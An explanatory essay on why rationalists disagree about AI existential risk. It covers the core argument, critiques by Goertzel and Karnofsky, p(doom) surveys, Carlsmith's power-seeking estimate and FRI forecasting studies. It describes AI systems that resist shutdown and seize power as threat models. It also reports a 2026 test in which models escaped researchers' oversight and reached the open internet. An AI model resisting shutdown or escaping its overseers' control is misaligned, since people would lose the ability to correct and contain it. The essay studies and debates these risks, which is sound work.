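# Why rationalists disagree about AI existential risk, and the case for and against taking it seriously

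## What is the argument, and who in the rationalist community disputes it?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who study how to reason and decide well. It formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly the forum LessWrong. Many of its members think artificial intelligence could kill everyone, which they call an existential risk. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The community did much to bring this risk to public attention, but its members have argued about it from the start, and some of the best-known objections came from people in or close to the community.

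Risk proponents think the danger is large enough to deserve serious action. Sceptics doubt the arguments for it, though many expect AI to keep improving quickly. Both sides use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence to mean AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work.

### The blogs and the institute

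The worry about AI came before the forum. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem in its own right. The institute turned most of its research to what people now call alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.

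The interest in rationality grew partly out of this. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was frustrated with how people reasoned on his mailing list and with his slow progress on AI safety, so he set out to teach the thinking skills that future safety researchers would need. In November 2006 he began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where they became known as the Sequences, and Hanson kept the old blog. The EA Forum lists Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, among the early regular contributors. In 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which he replaced with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Other writers also left LessWrong around 2013, and the site was nearly inactive by 2016. *A Brief History of LessWrong* credits its recovery to a team under Oliver Habryka, which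 relaunched the site in 2017.

The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, met some of the movement's future members that year. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that he associated them mainly with Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, and that they were already trying to persuade him of the argument about AI. The overlap matters because effective altruists came to control a good deal of philanthropic money.

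### Four claims

Risk proponents have put the argument in many ways. Most versions come down to four claims:

1. AI can come to exceed human ability.
2. Its goals may not be ours.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off.
4. A sufficiently capable system could succeed, even if people tried to stop it.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses the game of Go as a model of AI surpassing human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professional to never losing to the strongest. MIRI's researchers expect the same in other domains because they see no reason for progress to stop at human level.

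The second claim relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the view that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. So a machine could be brilliant at planning and have no interest in human welfare, and becoming cleverer would not by itself correct this. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it is not evidence about which ones developers are likely to build.

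The third claim comes from Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things are useful for almost any goal. MIRI uses the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way is an obstacle to that goal. Switching the machine off would leave the ball at the bottom, so a good enough planner will also act to prevent a shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. "Goal" here means only that the system keeps steering towards a particular result.

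The fourth claim is that if an AI system surpasses people economically, scientifically and militarily, people will lose any conflict with it over resources or control.

The conclusion depends on how strongly someone holds each of the four claims. That a superintelligence's goals may not be ours is a modest claim. MIRI holds the much stronger view that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods is very likely to have the wrong goals, and its research leadership would put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". If someone gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them, the four must average about 97 per cent to reach 90 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the result is 41 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and they leave out other routes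 to disaster. Ordinary doubts about each claim are enough to move someone from near-certainty to a probability that most people would still find alarming, and much of the community's internal dissent falls between the two.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel attacked the argument in October 2010, while he was trying to build an AGI himself. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, and for a time he had held the title of Director of Research there. Commenters on his blog, many of them influenced by the institute, had provoked him by saying they hoped his project would fail because its success would kill everybody.

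Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, disputed the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end to the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear written argument for this claim, so he reconstructed one. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into one with no respect for them. Past a certain level, an AGI will probably improve itself explosively (a "hard takeoff"). A hard takeoff from any design that nobody has proved safe will probably produce a system that does not respect humanity's right to exist.

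Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the point about random minds reasonably plausible, but doubted that human value is fragile, given how much it has already changed and how many forms it takes. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes from a takeoff.

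The disagreement about speed leads to a disagreement about what to do. Goertzel wanted to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics along with their cognition, and let humanity use what it learned to choose the next step, which could include pausing development. This is ordinary science if ability grows gradually, but if an early system can leap ahead, the experiment could itself cause the catastrophe. Goertzel acknowledged that anyone who believed the Scary Idea would see his plan that way.

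Goertzel also doubted that the institute's alternative could work. Nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like safety into a goal precise enough for a proof, and he suspected that any general intelligence running on affordable hardware would be unpredictable to some degree. He saw this as a reason to stop waiting for proofs, but a reader who already finds the takeoff premises convincing will see it as a reason for more alarm.

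Goertzel still considered AGI a potential existential risk and wrote that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, though he worried more about malicious people getting hold of early systems. He complained that the institute's supporters had shown something frightening to be possible and then talked as if they had shown it to be likely. LessWrong users took up the criticism at once. A thread under the same title (2010) reproduced his reconstruction, and by 1 November someone had posted a list of what the institute ought to publish. In January 2012 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a public exchange with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing points they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

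### Karnofsky's critique, and his change of mind

Karnofsky approached the question as someone deciding where donors' money should go. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that he did not see the Singularity Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his full reasons in a May 2012 LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Its three main objections support different conclusions.

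Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the institute on one point. The institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, whose goals would be in reasonable harmony with what people want. Even if it had designed one, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the safety argument, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent once someone switched the machine on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed for no trial run.

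Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best action itself. He thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that an AGI could too, in which case it would have no overarching aim and no reason to deceive anyone. He argued that by assuming an AGI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design.

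His remaining objection was that the whole scenario was too specific. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to meaningless, because AI would develop in a way nobody had pictured.

He also criticised the institute as an organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and, in his view, no good evidence for its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered clearly in writing by the institute. Like Goertzel, Karnofsky did not dismiss the subject, and he described reducing existential risks as a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

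By 2016 Karnofsky had gone from being a sceptic of funding such work to being an advocate of it, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In a longer account, he explained that in 2012 he had assumed that if hardly any experts endorsed the institute's arguments, they must have strong counterarguments that they weren't giving. Then he moved to San Francisco, met people who worked in machine learning, and found that most of their colleagues had no rebuttal; the topic did not interest them, or they were afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected the field to ignore it or pan it. Instead the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. None of the researchers he came across made the argument about tools that he had made. Reports from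 a safety conference in early 2015 finally convinced him, and he concluded that no academic field had expertise in the question.

Technical problems also weakened the tool proposal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, an agent looked easier to build than a tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. MIRI now adds the commercial objection that the leading AI companies are openly trying to make their models pursue goals.

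Karnofsky's reversal, sometimes cited as a victory for the risk proponents, was one in practical terms, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that his foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), would make the subject a major priority. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the foundation's grants to MIRI at over $14.7 million by July 2022. By his own account, the most important factor in his reversal was learning that experts' silence had not been hiding a refutation. That removes a reason for dismissing the argument but doesn't show that its premises are true. Karnofsky concluded that misaligned AI was a real and neglected risk, which falls well short of expecting doom, and he added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

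### What the doubters doubt

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "scepticism" as one position. Most of the community's dissenters accept some risk but reject the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. Hanson, who argued at length with Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI would advance, is one of them. The dissenters differ over where the argument goes wrong. Goertzel and the Karnofsky of 2012, for example, were both sceptics but had somewhat different objections.

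Some people doubt that AI will become superintelligent. Cal Newport, a computer scientist from outside the community, objects that Yudkowsky analyses what superintelligence would do without explaining how anybody will build it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compares this to lecturing on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. A safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models replied in the comments that a talk about fences would be sensible if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning one. He asked whether Newport thought superintelligence was impossible, more than twenty years off, or merely uncertain, and said that uncertainty would be no reason to stop talking about it.

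Others expect very capable machines but doubt that their goals would be dangerous. They can therefore believe that superintelligence is close without fearing it. Examples of this view include Goertzel's remarks on human value and the idea of an AGI that is only a tool.

Another worry is that the reasoning is a long chain of abstract argument, built without experiments to correct it by a small group of people who mostly agree with one another. Newport suspects that the rationalists had spent so many years on the hypothetical that ChatGPT's arrival felt to them like vindication. That may be true of some of them, but it would only explain why they hold the belief, which could still be correct.

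Some critics accept the danger but doubt that acting now would help. In 2012 Karnofsky compared parts of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. MIRI has since come close to its critics' view of the value of its early theory. By 2020 its leaders no longer expected their research to produce results in time, and MIRI now focuses on persuading the public and governments to halt AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

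## How far apart are the estimates, and why has debate not closed the gap?

People in this debate often state their position as p(doom), the probability they give to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. MIRI's leaders put theirs above 90 per cent unless there is an aggressive policy response. The typical superforecaster, a person with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions, has said less than half a per cent. Much of that gap is real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions. The same person could sensibly give 2 per cent to human extinction within ten years and 30 per cent to a permanent loss of control at any date.

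### What the rationalists' own surveys measure

The LessWrong census, which volunteers have run on and off since 2009, is the obvious source for the community's view, but a fault in its question about catastrophe limits its usefulness. The heading, "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", implied the chance of a disaster, while the text underneath specified the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without one. Someone who thought disaster 20 per cent likely would answer 20 if they went by the heading and 80 if they went by the text. The fault went uncorrected for at least one round and probably two.

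*2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023), written by the census's pseudonymous organiser, reports a median answer of 70 per cent, with the middle half of answers between 30 and 88 per cent. Of that year's 186 respondents, 161 answered this question. The 2023 census had 558 respondents, and the median was 65 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that most rationalists expect a disaster.

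Screwtape reworded the question for 2024 to ask for the probability that "the human race will NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe", meaning one "that wipes out more than 90% of humanity". A reader complained about the double negative, but the text now agreed with the heading, and the median fell to 30 per cent. Subtracting the earlier medians from 100 gives 30 and 35, so most earlier respondents had probably given the chance of survival. If so, the community's typical estimate has stayed at around a third. The subtraction is rough, because some respondents surely went by the heading.

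The corrected figure also covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could kill nine people in ten, so even it is not a p(doom). Most of the census questions about AI were about dates, and people who agree on a date can disagree completely about the danger. The median answer to "By what year do you think the singularity will occur?" was about 2042 in 2022 and 2040 in the next two rounds. The singularity is the point at which technological progress runs away from human control. In 2023 the median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030.

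The sample is also small and unusual. The census had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024. Of the 2024 respondents, 41 per cent had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, and 27 per cent had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page. Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of the site's users in general. The respondents are the committed members, and nobody knows how far they differ from people who only read the site. Screwtape ran the census again with *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) and planned to analyse the answers in January 2026. In June 2026, LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, still had no results from it.

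Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, draws a much larger response. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 participants and links to the raw answers of the roughly 5,500 who agreed to share them, but leaves detailed analysis for later posts. More respondents reduce random error but don't correct for who chose to respond. Both surveys describe people who like a particular kind of blog and are willing to fill in long questionnaires.

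### Safety researchers and the wider field

People who work on AI risk give high estimates, which is unsurprising because those who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies (*Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, which could happen without anyone dying. The median answer was 30 per cent for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, and 20 per cent for a loss caused by too little technical safety research.

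In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a survey before a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. The mean was higher, at 34 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The 59 include only people who agreed to have their answers published.

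The largest surveys of the wider field come from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at the main machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. Results from the latest round, held in December 2024, appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3 per cent and a median of 10 per cent to future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier the median had been 5 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

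AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people responded, down from 15 per cent in the previous round. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. In principle this could matter a great deal, because the people known to have given an estimate of 10 per cent or more make up only about 4 per cent of everyone invited, and the survey alone cannot show what the rest think.

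In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey method. In 2023, the researchers tried to limit bias in who responded by revealing little about the survey's content in the invitation and by offering payment. They think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of the loudest recent warnings have come from those companies, so the survey could also understate concern.

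I find the effect of wording more troubling than the response rate. In the 2022 round, the median for the general question was 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the general one, so at least one of these medians does not reflect a settled belief. Wording also affects the dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. A 56-year shift from phrasing makes these answers a poor guide to the year, and the probabilities of doom deserve similar caution.

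A quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. There is no consensus figure, but Hanania goes a little too far in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by taking this spread to mean that the field can't agree on anything. About three-quarters of those who answered put the chance at 1 per cent or higher, and few people would accept a risk that large to everyone alive.

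More recent warnings from individuals often cover a much shorter period. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Ten per cent within a decade is a far stronger claim than the researchers' median of 10 per cent with no deadline. If the risk stayed at that level every decade, the cumulative risk would reach about 54 per cent by 2100.

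*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone with a fairly low p(doom) could share that view about policy.

### Forecasters, and which numbers can be compared

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, asked the same people about more than one outcome in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13 and 12 per cent. Changing the outcome from extinction to the death of more than a tenth of humanity therefore raised the superforecasters' median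 more than fivefold, with no change in their views about AI.

FRI put a similar question to a panel of experts in May and June 2026. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of an article by that news agency, calls FRI's polling the best attempt it knows of to forecast such risks. The panel gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of people by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. So two people could agree about how dangerous slow and rapid progress would be and still have very different overall estimates, because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

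| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 | Over 90% of people die, from any cause | 2100 | 30% |
| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 10% |
| FRI expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
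| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

Some of these outcomes include others. Any event that kills everyone also kills nine in ten and one in ten, so a consistent person must give the broader outcome at least as high a probability. Disempowerment does not fit that order, because machines could take control permanently without killing anybody. The researchers' 10 per cent and the FRI panel's 10 per cent are therefore the same number for different events.

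Many of the estimates also depend on unstated assumptions about regulation. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be counting on governments to ban or restrain the technology. MIRI gives its figure of over 90 per cent on the assumption that governments do not. A person who expected strong regulation could accept MIRI's figure and still give a much lower one for what will actually happen. The two figures therefore don't estimate quite the same thing, though this can't account for the whole gap between 90 and 0.38 per cent.

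### Carlsmith's calculation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the reasoning behind such a number visible. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65 per cent).
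2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
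6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent. With 0.9 at every step, the answer would be 53 per cent, about ten times as high.

Carlsmith did not claim much precision. His own low and high inputs gave results from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what was on his mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. His figure also covers only one type of scenario, and only up to 2070, as a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out when comparing it with Bensinger's higher numbers.

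He also invited reviewers to fill in their own probabilities. Their answers ranged from well under one in a million to more than 77 per cent, so using the same template did not bring their estimates closer together.

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest answer. He used a shorter, three-step version that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. Carlsmith gave 65 per cent to the systems being feasible by 2070, 35 per cent to alignment being much harder than building something dangerous but attractive, and 20 per cent to the misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent. His hope came mostly from the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected.

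Substituting Soares's numbers into Carlsmith's estimate one at a time shows where the two disagreed. Using only Soares's view of how soon the systems will arrive would raise the estimate from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent. Using only his view of the last step would raise it to 22 per cent. They disagreed most about whether people could contain the damage if alignment failed, less about how hard alignment is, and hardly at all about timelines.

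### Does multiplying many steps bias the answer?

Soares also objected to the method. Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy: one can make almost anything look improbable by cutting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a chance of about a half and arrived at roughly 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

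Yudkowsky thinks several errors combine here. People forget how much they would learn if the early stages went the unexpected way. A candidate who has survived three rounds he was expected to lose is stronger than he looked, so his chances in the fourth are better than even. People are also reluctant to give any stage 98 per cent, because it sounds overconfident, and they leave out other paths to the same result.

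Carlsmith had guarded against some of this. He estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had happened, and his three-step version gave about the same answer as his six-step one. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because he already knew the six-step answer when he chose the numbers for the three-step version.

The objection can also be turned against risk proponents. Soares has argued elsewhere that disaster has many routes and survival needs many things to go right. If survival needs six things and each has a 90 per cent chance, survival gets 53 per cent and doom gets 47. Doom looks that likely only because survival was divided into stages. Multiplying stages lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome is divided, so the bias in Carlsmith's estimate does not show that the true figure is high. It would be safer to divide the problem both ways and see whether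 the two answers agree. I think the calculation is more useful for finding which step two people disagree about than for the final number.

### Two months of structured argument

If the gap came from people misunderstanding each other, discussion with clear definitions should shrink it. FRI tried this in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. FRI recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and revised their forecasts. Everyone used the same deadline of 2100 and defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

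Over two months, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and required that the answers be available by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests what AI systems can do, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes could be expected to close the gap between the groups by about one percentage point, out of roughly 20.

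This figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one was, so a surprising answer could shift people's estimates further. Some evidence on the crux has already appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr reports that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. But getting out of a test is much easier than continuing to run while people try to shut the system down.

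The researchers concluded that the two groups differed mainly in their long-run expectations and general worldview. Sceptics pointed out that large changes have tended to happen slowly, and they wanted very strong evidence for such a drastic claim. The concerned group thought that the arrival of something smarter than people was itself a reason for alarm.

Over a thousand years the groups were much closer. The median estimate of the chance that AI would have severe negative effects was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent in the concerned group. These effects included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The researchers had broadened the outcome as well as extended the deadline, and the result does not show which change mattered more, so the disagreement may not have been only about timing. The result does show that many of the sceptics were not complacent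 about AI in general.

The study had only twenty-two participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters and the concerned participants were specialists, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having chosen to work on the problem. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the disagreement would go away if people sat down and listened to each other.

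### Why a shared method is not enough

Rationalists have a particular reason to find this disagreement embarrassing. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two ideally rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. The theorem is well known on LessWrong, and Hanson has written on what it implies for ordinary arguments. The community also teaches Bayes' theorem as a method for working out how far to change one's mind when new evidence comes in.

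But Bayes' theorem does not supply a starting probability, and Aumann's result applies only to people who share one. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance and another thinks 25 per cent. Both then see evidence they agree is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The first should move to about 0.5 per cent and the second to about 62 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 62. To reach 25 per cent, the first person would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise.

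People usually base their starting estimate on a comparison with something more familiar. Those who compare AI to earlier technologies, hardly any of which threatened to wipe out humanity, start with a tiny probability, while those who compare it to the arrival of a more capable species start with a high one. Neither side can check the other's comparison for mistakes as it could check a calculation. In most fields, outcomes would eventually show who had chosen badly, but an existential catastrophe can't happen repeatedly, and the FRI participants found little before 2030 that would distinguish their views.

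Some of the disagreement also comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on their knowledge of AI safety concepts and their views on the arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters: some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. This is close to the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

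Risk proponents can fairly say that some experts have rejected an argument they have never encountered, as Karnofsky also found when he looked for rebuttals. But Field measured familiarity and concern only once, so his survey cannot show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who already find the subject worrying are more likely to read about it and those who think it silly will stop early. The FRI sceptics are a useful check, because they spent two months with the arguments and the people who believed them, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

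## Is machine capability a matter of skills or of facts?

Many people think an AI could know a great deal and still lack skill, just as someone who has read every book on swimming may still sink in a pool. Developers have trained language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but reading about laboratories, armies and governments isn't the same as running them. A sceptic may conclude that knowledge alone will not make a machine dangerous, and that a very low starting estimate of the risk is therefore reasonable.

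This doubt comes from the skill-based view, which holds that capability consists of abilities gained by acting and failing rather than a stock of facts. Philosophers distinguish knowledge of facts (knowing-that), such as that London is in England, from the ability to do something (knowing-how), such as ride a bicycle. The fullest defence of the skill-based view on LessWrong ends with a warning, although people often find the view reassuring.

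### Ryle's chess player

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous while attacking the doctrine that acting intelligently means first thinking of the right propositions and then acting on them. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid opponent doesn't. The opponent could memorize every rule and tactical maxim the clever player could think of and still play badly, because he would not notice which maxim suited the position or would not see how to apply it.

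One could reply that the weak player lacks some further facts, about when to use each maxim. Ryle's answer was that this leads to a regress:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering, intelligently, a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, for example by picking the wrong rule.
3. So considering the rule intelligently requires first considering another rule, about how to choose rules.
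4. The same is true of that rule, and so on without end.

If the supposition were true, nobody could begin to act intelligently. Ryle compared it to a world in which everyone hopes to borrow money but nobody has any to lend. People plainly do act intelligently, so some intelligence must lie in the action itself.

He borrowed another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still can't see it. The teacher could go on adding sentences forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference.

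Ryle also thought that knowing-that depends on knowing-how. A scientist has to know how to investigate before discovering anything, and a fact is of little use to someone who cannot work with it. Suppose a man has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed, a village on the way, even when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley. Ryle called this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession".

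Ryle counted mathematics, philosophy, tactics and scientific method as knowing-how too. By his standard, a system that can reliably repair a faulty computer program has a skill, even though it has no body and learned from text. Many sceptics would say that language models have only museum-possession of knowledge, but Ryle's contrast is between reciting and performing, not between machines and people. The same machine could perform well at one task and merely recite at another.

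### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for decades. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing-how is a species of knowing-that. Their example is Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. In the simplified version of their theory given in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, this means she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". Roughly, she has to grasp the fact as a rider would, not as a spectator would.

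The theory needs an answer to the regress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains one based on the difference between intentional and accidental action. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. So only intentional actions need to draw on knowing-how. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she need not intentionally call that fact to mind. If she can use the fact automatically, doing so requires no further rule, and the regress stops. Stanley later added that if using a fact always required a further act of knowing-how, using a skill should require one too, so Ryle would face the same regress.

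The swimming pool example is a harder problem for the theory. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but she would still drown. Stanley and Williamson can reply that she does not know the fact in the practical way. Critics object that "in the practical way" only renames the knowing-how that the theory was supposed to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the reply doesn't solve the problem. A rejoinder in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* is that the regress returns, because one can still ask whether the person considered the fact in the right way.

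The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program. A program breaks a complex task into small operations that the system can already perform. Someone who represents swimming in this way, as instructions she can carry out, can therefore swim. The dispute remains open. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls Stanley and Williamson's proposal highly contested and notes that philosophers have since produced alternatives on both sides.

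### What the machine case needs from philosophy

The argument about AI does not depend on which side is right. Both can agree that the beginner believes a true statement she has heard about how to swim, and would still drown. Ryle's followers think she lacks a kind of knowledge that is different from knowing facts, while Stanley and Williamson think she knows a fact in the wrong way. A machine that had whatever she lacks would be equally capable on either view.

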